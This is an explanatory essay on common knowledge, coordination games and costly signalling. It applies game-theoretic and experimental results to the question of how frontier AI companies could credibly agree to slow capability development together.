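# Common knowledge and costly signalling in coordination on AI risk

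## Why slowing AI down together needs common knowledge

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists use the idea to explain how people act together when none of them would want to act alone. They use it to explain, for example, why drivers keep to one side of the road and why a crowd can turn against a government that most of its members had long disliked in private. A newer application is to artificial intelligence, where many researchers, company heads and officials say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, yet each hesitates to slow down while the others carry on.

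The problem is worst for frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general models. Leaders who fear a catastrophe also fear that a rival will overtake them. If their company slows alone, it gives up revenue and influence, and the danger remains because the rival may build the dangerous system anyway. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies spoke in favour of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is that each firm may reason that if it holds back, a rival will not.

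### What an announcement adds

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows how shared knowledge differs from common knowledge. Every student in a class arrives knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. This is shared knowledge, because everyone knows the fact but may not know that the others do. Then one student says aloud that Peter will be late again. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but the fact becomes common knowledge because each now knows that the others know, and that the others know that she knows.

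An old puzzle in the encyclopedia shows how this can change what people do. Several friends eat spareribs at a picnic, and two of them have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Everyone can see at least one messy face, so everyone already knows that someone is messy. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner can then reason, "If my face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces, known that the cook meant her, and wiped her face at the first ring. She didn't, so I must be messy too." At the second ring both wipe their faces. With ten messy diners it takes ten rings. Without the announcement the reasoning never starts, because a lone messy diner would have had no reason to act at the first ring.

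David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). On his account, common knowledge of a fact rests on some state of affairs, such as the student's remark. Everyone has reason to believe that the remark took place. The remark gives everyone reason to believe the fact itself, and also to believe that everyone else has reason to believe the remark took place. People who credit one another with ordinary powers of reasoning can then work out as many further levels as they need, so nobody has to think an endless series of thoughts.

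Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976. His definition starts with a list of all the states the world could be in. Each person's information divides that list into cells, and she cannot tell apart the states inside one cell. She knows a fact if it holds in every state of the cell she is in. To find what is common knowledge, we start with her cell, add every cell of any person that overlaps with it, and keep adding overlapping cells until the block stops growing. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds everywhere in the block. A single chain of doubt is therefore enough to prevent common knowledge. If Alice cannot rule out a state in which Bob cannot rule out a state in which the fact is false, they do not have common knowledge of it, even if both are sure of the fact itself.

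### Two companies, slow or race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below already account for the danger and differ only in what a company earns by racing while its rival slows down.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff, stag hunt | Payoff, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 4 | 4 |
| Race | Slow | 3 | 5 |
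| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Slow | Race | 0 | 0 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game, a company does best to slow if its rival slows (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to race if its rival races (2 rather than 0). Both companies slowing and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they slow, but neither can reach it alone.

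Suppose a company thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*. Slowing then earns the company 4*q* on average, and racing earns it 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Slowing is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* must be at least two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to slow expects 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so it races even though it sincerely wants a joint slowdown.

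The rival, B, faces the same calculation and will slow only if it thinks A is at least two-thirds likely to slow. A therefore has to consider what B believes about A, and so also what B believes A believes about B. Two boards may each have privately concluded that the race is reckless, yet keep racing because each is waiting for evidence that the other will slow.

If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing earns 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which exceeds 4*q* for every possible *q*. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Common knowledge of the danger doesn't solve it, because the danger is already in the payoffs and neither company is missing any information. Even if A were certain that B would slow, A would still race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Changing the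 payoffs could help, for example through a penalty for racing, or through repeated dealings in which a company that races today loses its rival's cooperation tomorrow.

### Which game are they in?

Researchers disagree about which game best describes an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence. It rejects that tenet, arguing that racing raises several risks, may bring smaller rewards than its advocates suppose, and makes opponents more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that it fits a "trust dilemma" better. A trust dilemma is another name for a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

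*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models states, and both games appear in it. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The game they face depends mainly on how far one side leads and on how much harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do compared with the prize for winning. If the states rate that harm high enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they rate it low enough, both race, and some of these cases are prisoner's dilemmas. Between these extremes are cases where both would rather pause together but each fears that the other will exploit its pause, and cases where the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake. Racing dominates when the two sides are nearly level. The model does not establish that this result applies to companies, but if it does, close competitors are the hardest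 case.

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to a sprint. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Once the more capable company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing together is attractive because profits grow faster than when both keep pace with the threshold. The difference is (1 − *g*)(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, α measures how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. If both companies start at the threshold, they do better by pacing than by racing only if the disaster risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is at least as large as this difference.

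The model has three zones. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. When the risk is high, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium but unrestrained racing is not. In the middle zone, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the stag hunt, so the outcome depends on the firms' beliefs about each other. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of disaster. Executives who also care about everyone else's losses would find restraint easier. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more profitable.

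Another possibility is that companies see no dilemma from one month to the next. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock, a game in which the players gain nothing by cooperating. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 in total. Two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse than safe players once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Companies that disagree about this risk would therefore disagree about which game they are playing.

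The case for common knowledge as a remedy therefore applies only where joint restraint would last once it began, and where doubt about each other is stopping the companies from starting.

### Messages that never suffice

Sending the rival a message may not be enough, as the coordinated attack problem from computer science illustrates. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) traces the problem to Jim Gray in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they win, but if one attacks alone it loses. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

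One general sends another a message to attack at dawn. The message arrives, so the second general knows the plan, but the first does not know that it arrived and will not attack without knowing. The second general therefore sends back a confirmation, which also arrives. Now the second general does not know whether the first received it, or whether the first is still hesitating. A third message settles that doubt, but the first general does not know whether it arrived. No matter how many messages get through, whoever sent the last one does not know whether it arrived.

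*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough. If some number were enough, there would be a smallest such number. The general who sent the last of these messages could not tell whether it arrived, and so would have to allow that one fewer got through. One fewer is not enough, so that general would stay put, and the smallest number would not be enough either.

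The generals demand certainty, but real decision-makers seldom do. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a version of the problem remains even when the players only weigh probabilities. Two players must coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. The reasoning is easiest to follow with the two companies and their stag hunt payoffs.

Suppose a new training method has an even chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those of the stag hunt, and if it is harmless, racing is best whatever the rival does. Only A's laboratory finds out which it is. When the method is dangerous, A's computer automatically sends B's a message, B's automatically confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does, on average after a hundred messages.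 Each company then sees how many messages it has received and chooses whether to race.

1. If A has found no danger, it races.
2. If B has received nothing, then either there is no danger or the first message went astray. The second possibility has a probability of about 1 percent, so B races.
3. Suppose A has found the danger and received no confirmation. Either its message went astray (probability 0.01) or the message arrived and B's confirmation went astray (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that B never heard is thus 0.01 out of 0.0199, or 50.25 percent, and a company that never heard races. B is at most 49.75 percent likely to slow. A needs two-thirds, so A races.
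4. Suppose B has received one message and heard nothing after confirming it. By the same arithmetic there is a 50.25 percent chance that the confirmation never reached A, which leaves A in the position of step 3, where it races. So B races.

The same argument applies after two messages, ten or a hundred. Even when both companies know that the method is dangerous, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, they still race. This result depends largely on the threshold. If slowing were worthwhile at 40 percent confidence, the argument would break down at step 3.

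### Doing without certainty

One objection to these results is that common knowledge, strictly defined, may never occur in practice. The slightest doubt at any level destroys it, and nobody is ever completely certain that another person heard, understood and believed an announcement. Yet people arrange dinners by text message every day, so they cannot need common knowledge in the strict sense.

Uncertainty about timing can also prevent common knowledge. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1990 that a fact can become common knowledge, as they defined it, only if everyone comes to know it at the same instant. If a message may take either one second or two to arrive, and the receiver does not know when it was sent, its content never becomes common knowledge, however long the two parties wait. By this standard, the participants in a video call have no common knowledge of anything said in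 it. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) changes the definition by tying knowledge to events instead of clock time. It is enough that the sender, as she sends, knows that the receiver, as she receives, will know that the sender knew, and so on. Under this definition, even a letter sent by carrier pigeon can create common knowledge, provided that pigeons always arrive. Companies therefore don't have to read a statement at the same moment, as long as they are sure that it reaches everyone.

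The standard reply to doubts about whether slowing AI down together needs common knowledge is common *p*-belief. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced this idea, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*". If *p* is 0.9, for example, each person must be at least 90 percent sure of the fact, at least 90 percent sure that all the others are that sure of it too, and so on without end. Instead of checking each level, it is enough to find an event that, whenever it happens, makes everyone believe with probability at least *p* that it has happened and believe with probability at least *p* that the fact is true.

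The two companies can illustrate this in a simpler setting without automatic confirmations. A sends B one message saying that it will slow, and the message has a 90 percent chance of arriving. A plans to slow after sending it, and B plans to slow if it receives it. When the message arrives, B is certain that it arrived and A is 90 percent sure. Its arrival is therefore common 0.9-belief, well above the two-thirds that slowing requires. A expects a payoff of 3.6 from slowing and 2.9 from racing. B, having received the message, expects 4 from slowing and 3 from racing. Neither wants to change its plan, even though they lack common knowledge in the strict sense.

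In the electronic mail game, companies don't reach common *p*-belief at two-thirds even with much more reliable messages and dozens of levels of shared knowledge. A company may know a great deal about what its rival knows, but at every stage it thinks the rival is less than 50 percent likely to have got as far as it has. This happens because of the confirmations. If company A sent a single message with a 99 percent chance of arriving and expected no reply, it would be 99 percent confident that its rival had received it. If A expects a confirmation and none arrives, its confidence falls to 49.75 percent. A chain of private confirmations can therefore be worse than one clear announcement.

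Coordination is also harder with more companies. Suppose that slowing is worth 4 to a company if every rival slows and 0 if even one races, and that the company is 90 percent sure of each rival separately. With one rival, it slows. With four, if its doubts about them are independent, it is only about 66 percent sure (0.9⁴) that all will slow. That is just short of the two-thirds it needs, so it races. An announcement that all five companies watch together removes much of this problem, because their doubts about who has heard it are no longer independent.

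Common *p*-belief makes a joint slowdown possible but does not guarantee it. Both companies racing is still an equilibrium, so a company that expects the other to race will race too.

### What people do in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people respond to these distinctions. Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014) asked participants to imagine situations structured like a stag hunt, where they could work with a partner for a larger reward or settle for a smaller one alone. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes one version in which two hunters cannot talk to each other. Participants chose the joint hunt more often when a public smoke signal announced the large quarry than when the news travelled through a series of one-way messages. According to Bolander and colleagues, experiments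 on bystanders in emergencies, charity and indirect speech consistently found that people choose differently when information is public, though some also found that people barely distinguish one depth of shared knowledge from another.

Bolander and colleagues tested that weakness in a game with money at stake. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, at some time between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen if both arrive before nine; otherwise both should go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 has to allow for a coworker who comes at 9:00 and goes straight to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to allow for a coworker who came at 8:50 and has that worry. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time back to 8:10, so the only plan that can never fail is always to go to the office.

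Almost nobody followed it. The researchers recruited 680 people online to play in pairs for up to ten rounds. Each player started with a $10 bonus and could lose as much as $9.21 of it in one failure to coordinate. Another 122 Danish students played a longer version without pay. Across the groups, about nine in ten chose the canteen at 8:40 and about half did at 8:50. Two people who always chose the office, and said they were sure, would have kept $9.80 each. The average online player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 online pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left. When asked afterwards for a time by which it would be safe to go to the canteen, fewer than 4 percent correctly answered that there is none.

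Bolander and colleagues call this a curse, and it did reduce the players' earnings. But the losses were concentrated among arrivals around 8:50. When both players arrived earlier than that, they met in the canteen more than 80 percent of the time. Treating several levels of shared knowledge as good enough worked well for players when those around them did the same, but badly for those who arrived close to 8:50. In a slowdown among companies, the same problem would arise where a company is only just persuaded.

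In a study that appeared in August 2026, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker examined how people come to such judgments. Sixty participants, after exclusions, read stories about two people, Edward and Sally. In one version, both are standing in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Edward sees the crash and Sally hears about it from her roommate, who mentions that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that she knows. In a third, each learns that the other knows, but only through the roommate. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward held beliefs of growing depth, from "a car crash just happened" to thoughts about what Sally knows about what Edward knows. When Edward and Sally saw the crash together, average certainty was 87.7 out of 100 for the crash itself and 76.2 for beliefs with two layers, then hardly fell for four layers (74.1) and six (72.5). Certainty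 was far lower in the other two versions.

Nobody can follow a belief with 18 layers, so the researchers asked whether Edward would have reason to hold one. For the public crash, 63.3 percent said he would. When Sally knew about Edward but he didn't know about her, 23.3 percent still said so, though logically none should have. A second study, with 57 participants, used cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. The 18-layer belief was accepted by 89.5 percent when the guards were in the open and could see each other, compared with 17.5 percent when each watched from behind the shelves, unaware of the other.

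These are small studies of judgments about fictional characters, with no money at stake, and they do not show what an executive would do with a company at risk. They do suggest that people handle the seemingly infinite levels of common knowledge by noticing that an event is public and inferring the rest. They also show people reading too much into private information. De Freitas and colleagues admit that two of the three of them made the same mistake when designing the study, crediting a character with a deeper belief than his information allowed, until the third noticed.

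### Public events

A public event is something that people observe while observing that others observe it too. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe explained many ceremonies this way. A congregation learns nothing new by repeating words it has known since childhood, but each member hears the others say them. People sitting in a circle facing inwards can see the speaker and also see one another paying attention. Chwe found the same logic in advertising. When a product is worth more if others use it too, a company will pay more per viewer to advertise it in a broadcast that the whole country watches. Ten advertisements that each reach a different two million people have the same total audience as one that reaches twenty million, but only in the single broadcast does every viewer know how many others have seen it.

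Private assurances between heads of AI companies, or a leaked internal memo, can inform every company but leave each unsure what its rivals know. A joint statement in the news removes much of that doubt. Public agreement that AI is dangerous can establish which game the companies are in, but in the stag hunt, racing together is still an equilibrium after everyone has acknowledged the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a convention in Lewis's sense requires common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality and of their intention to follow one particular equilibrium. So the companies would have to state publicly what they plan to do, as well as that they think AI is dangerous.

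An announced plan is only useful if others believe it. If a company with stag hunt payoffs announces that it will slow down and expects its rival to believe it, the company does best to keep its word, because it gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing. A company with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would make the same announcement, because it gets 5 by racing if the rival is persuaded to slow. The rival can't tell from the announcement which payoffs the company has. If the announcement is cheap talk, meaning that sending it requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the sender, everyone may have heard it and know that everyone else has, yet not be two-thirds sure that the company will slow.

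## Why a costly signal is believed when a statement is not

Cheap talk costs the sender nothing, but it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who does not. Suppose an able Sally would be bored in an undemanding job, and a less able Sally would be miserable in a demanding one. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work. Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she always claims to be able, and the employer learns nothing.

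Often a speaker has reason to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a speaker can be believed only by being vague. Suppose a company knows how dangerous a new training method is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. It wants its rival to think the danger is 10 points higher than it is, because it gains from the rival's caution. An exact figure would not be credible, because if the rival subtracted 10 from whatever it heard, the company would add 20.

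A rough report can be credible, however. Suppose the company reports "low" for any danger below 30 and "high" for anything above. The rival then estimates 15 on hearing "low" and 65 on hearing "high". A company whose true figure is 20 would like the rival to believe 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, its best report is the true one, "low". If the company wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, it could credibly use three categories. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, the rival could learn nothing from its report. Sobel and Crawford proved more generally that talk can be more informative the closer the two sides' interests are.

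Farrell and Rabin argue that real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a speaker's words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In theory, a listener could ignore everything the speaker says even when their interests coincide, which would leave the speaker no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd among people who share a language.

### A promise to cooperate

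A listener can apply two tests to a promise. Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker does best to keep it once the listener believes it. They call it self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. In the stag hunt it passes the first, but Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that it can still fail the second and then carry no information.

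Aumann's argument applies to the stag hunt between the two AI companies. A company that means to slow wants its rival to slow too. But so does a company that means to race because slowing seems too risky, since it gets 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races. Both would promise to slow, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind of company it faces. The argument depends on this difference in payoffs, because a company that got 2 from racing whatever its rival did would gain nothing by lying.

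Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would help anyway. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played for money in anonymous pairs that changed every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent the other a slip of paper stating her intended move. In one version of the game, cooperating was worthwhile only for a player at least two-thirds sure that her partner would cooperate, the same threshold as for the two companies. Without messages, players in that version cooperated 40 percent of the time, and both members of a pair cooperated in 21 percent of cases. With messages, the figures were 90 and 84 percent.

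Talk was useless in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where 79 percent of the messages promised cooperation but only about one in ten of the senders who promised it cooperated. The receivers rarely believed them. Talk also helped much less in the stag hunt when senders chose their move before writing the message. Charness also cites a less encouraging experiment in which both players sent messages. They announced cooperation 81 percent of the time but cooperated only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when they could not communicate.

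An AI company faces a harder problem than these players, who could all see the payoff table. It can't see its rival's payoffs, so it has to look for an action that a rival with stag hunt payoffs would take and a rival with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would not.

### A price that only the sincere will pay

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) explains how an act can distinguish between people who say the same thing. In its numerical example, an employer can't tell which applicants produce 1 and which produce 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones a half, counting effort and time as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

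Meeting the education requirement, *y*\*, raises an applicant's wage by 1. Meeting it costs the less productive applicants *y*\*, so they don't do it if *y*\* is more than 1. It costs the more productive applicants only *y*\*/2, so they do it if *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's later experience with them confirms that education indicates productivity.

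Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality being signalled. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it, however high the cost. Economists call the general version of this requirement the Spence–Mirrlees condition, which the encyclopedia entry *Signaling Games* (2007) lists among the theory's basic terms.

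The sorting can also be wasteful. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no further information and costs the productive applicants more. If fewer than half the applicants are of the less productive kind, even the more productive applicants would be better off if nobody could signal and the employer paid everyone a wage equal to the applicants' average productivity.

The same reasoning applies to a company that holds back a finished AI model to show a rival that it takes the danger seriously. Suppose winning the rival's trust is worth 10. Each week of delay costs a cautious company 1, because it wants the time for safety tests anyway, and an indifferent company 3, because it gets nothing in return for the lost sales.

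| Length of delay | Cost to a cautious company | Cost to an indifferent company | Who would delay to win trust worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 3 | 9 | Both |
| 5 weeks | 5 | 15 | Only the cautious company |
| 9 weeks | 9 | 27 | Only the cautious company |
| 11 weeks | 11 | 33 | Neither |

Only a delay of between 3.3 and 10 weeks distinguishes the two companies. If each week of delay reduced each company's payoff by 2, both would accept any delay shorter than five weeks and reject any longer one, so the rival could learn nothing from a delay of any length.

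The example assumes that trust is worth the same to both companies, but it may be worth more to the insincere one. In the two-company game, persuading a rival to slow raises a company's payoff from 2 to 4 if it has stag hunt payoffs and from 2 to 5 if it has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so the company that means to cheat gains 50% more. The indifferent company would copy a delay of up to five weeks if trust were worth 15 to it, and any delay that the cautious company would be willing to accept if trust were worth 30 to it.

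A delay may also cost a company little for reasons unrelated to caution. A company with few customers loses little by waiting, and one whose model isn't ready loses nothing. Spence noted that a signal's cost may track one quality and not another, in which case observers learn about the wrong thing. A rival that sees a long delay has to work out what the delay cost that company, and what it would have cost if the company didn't care about safety.

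### How far a signal should move belief

Few real signals separate the sincere from the insincere perfectly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an imperfect signal is worth. Suppose an observer thinks it 50 percent likely that a company is sincere about slowing down. The company then signs a public statement that 90 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of insincere ones would sign. The probability that it is sincere becomes

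(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53 percent.

Suppose instead that the company does something expensive, which 60 percent of sincere companies would do but only 5 percent of insincere ones. The probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.325, or about 92 percent.

Fewer sincere companies would take the expensive step than would sign the statement, but the step is much better evidence of sincerity. This is because sincere companies are 12 times as likely as insincere ones to take the step, and only 1.125 times as likely to sign the statement.

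Refusing to sign can be more informative than signing. 10 percent of sincere companies would refuse, compared with 20 percent of insincere ones, so a refusal lowers the probability that a company is sincere from 50 to 33 percent. Not taking the expensive step lowers it from 50 to about 30 percent, even though 40 percent of sincere companies would not take it either.

The observer's starting belief matters too. An observer who begins at 10 percent reaches only 57 percent after seeing the expensive act, still below the two-thirds that a company in the stag hunt needs. In real cases, nobody knows how often sincere and insincere senders would perform the act. The rate for insincere senders is particularly hard to judge because it concerns what a company would have done with different motives.

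### Four ways to pay

Political scientists used Spence's idea to explain how governments make threats believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two methods. A leader can tie her hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish her only if she backs down. Or she can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, and bear the expense immediately, whatever happens later. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff and that the model does not explain why.

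Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms. The two new ones are instalment costs, which the sender will incur in future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can offset by keeping its word.

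The money a government spends on building a military base abroad is a sunk cost, and the money it will spend on running the base is an instalment cost. A government that evacuates its citizens from a border area during a crisis incurs a reducible cost, because the evacuation saves lives if the government goes to war but is largely wasted if it doesn't.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, applied the four mechanisms to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

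| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the final cost depend on keeping its word? | An example for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

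CSET's report defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. That definition fits tying hands well but not sunk costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word. The report's case studies cover military AI, the American government's support for "democratic AI", and companies' releases of language models, including Anthropic's delayed release of Claude.

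Some of CSET's examples are costly only under a further condition. A public commitment to test AI models ties a company's hands only if somebody can detect a breach and penalize the company for it. Otherwise, the commitment is cheap talk. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that companies may view the costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. An outsider can therefore easily misjudge what an act cost the company, or whether the company meant it as a signal.

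Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults online. They read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Each participant read about only one mechanism and one level of cost, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

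| Mechanism in Quek's experiments | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and firmly tied hands made the threat more credible, but low costs of either kind did not. Ratings fell slightly at low cost, though the drop could have been due to chance. Fearon had suggested a possible explanation, that a half-hearted signal reveals weak resolve. Instalment costs had the weakest effect, and the rise in credibility from no cost to high cost could also have been due to chance. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both low and high levels.

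The ratings for a threat with no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, although X paid nothing in each case. The wording of the four descriptions must have affected people's answers, so comparisons are safest within a row. Quek's participants were also judging threats between imaginary countries, and the results may not carry over to promises of restraint between companies. If they do, a token sacrifice may achieve no more than a free statement, unless the company would recover the cost by keeping its word.

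### Reassurance

AI companies that want a joint slowdown need to send a reassurance signal, a sign that the sender will cooperate if others do. Kydd (2000) developed the standard model of such signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. Each side has either stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma payoffs and doesn't know which the other has. The two sides can deal with a smaller matter before a larger one. Kydd found that they can reassure each other if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

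The payoffs of the two AI companies can illustrate the logic. Suppose each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is sincere, meaning that it has stag hunt payoffs. In a single round neither would slow, because each needs to be two-thirds sure. Now suppose they play two rounds, with 60 percent of the stakes in the first and 40 percent in the second. Sincere companies slow in the first round and insincere ones race. In the second round, a sincere company slows only if both slowed in the first. Neither kind of company gains by departing from this plan:

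- **A sincere company that slows first** gets 4 in total if its rival is sincere. If the rival is insincere, it gets nothing in the first round and 0.8 in the second. Its average is 2.4.
- **A sincere company that races first** gets 2.6 from a sincere rival, which then stops trusting it, and 2 from an insincere one. Its average is 2.3, so it prefers to slow.
- **An insincere company that races first** gets 3.8 from a sincere rival and 2 from an insincere one. Its average is 2.9.
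- **An insincere company that slows first, so that it can cheat later,** gets 4.4 from a sincere rival and 0.8 from an insincere one. Its average is 2.6, so it prefers to race at once.

The first round therefore reveals who is sincere, and two sincere companies can slow together in the second. This works only if the first step carries between half and two-thirds of the stakes. Insincere companies would copy a smaller step to exploit their rivals later, and sincere companies would not dare to take a larger one. When the companies start with less than about 29 percent trust in each other, no first step is both large enough to deter the insincere and small enough for the sincere to risk.

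Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* that the signals affected players in the directions the model predicts. This supports the mechanism, but it does not show how much trust a given sacrifice would create outside the laboratory.

In the example, a sincere company that meets an insincere rival loses 1.2 by having slowed first. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states typically face a similar loss when they try to reassure a rival, and that this makes reassuring harder than threatening. A leader who truly intends to fight loses nothing by promising it publicly, because she will never have to back down. The weapons she buys are also useful to her if war comes. A state that wants to prove it is peaceful usually has to give up arms or territory it could have taken, which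 leaves it more exposed to its rival and to third parties.

According to Yoder, tying hands is also less useful for reassurance, because citizens often punish leaders for making concessions to an adversary and seldom for withdrawing them. Companies could face a similar problem. Investors who dislike a slowdown would hardly punish a chief executive for abandoning one, so someone else, such as employees, customers or a court, would have to enforce a pledge to slow down.

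Yoder identifies two more obstacles. A rising power has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong. Rivals could suspect the same of an AI company that calls for restraint while it is behind. It can also be unclear which goal a cooperative act reflects. Yoder illustrates this with an uncooperative act, China's assertiveness in the South China Sea, which could reflect an attachment to those particular islands or an ambition to control trade routes. Similarly, a company that holds back a model because it fears misuse by hackers may have no wish to slow AI in general.

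Some sincere companies will not send a costly signal because of what they would have to give up, so silence is weaker evidence of bad faith than it would be if they could reassure others without giving anything up. The most practical signals may be those that let a sincere company recover part of what it gives up, such as a delay that it uses to run tests it wanted to run anyway.

### Signals of good intent from AI developers

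*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signalling" for all the ways developers can indicate that their technology and methods benefit society, including published principles, test results, independent audits and conduct that nobody intended as a message. Rosenstock argues that statements of ethical commitment are informative only if the companies that make them also tend to behave accordingly.

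Outsiders may learn nothing about what a company will do from its ethical principles, even if the people who wrote them were sincere, because the company's conduct depends on its incentives and internal rules as well as on the writers' intentions. Similarly, a chief executive's sincere warning about AI is better evidence of that person's beliefs than of the company's future behaviour.

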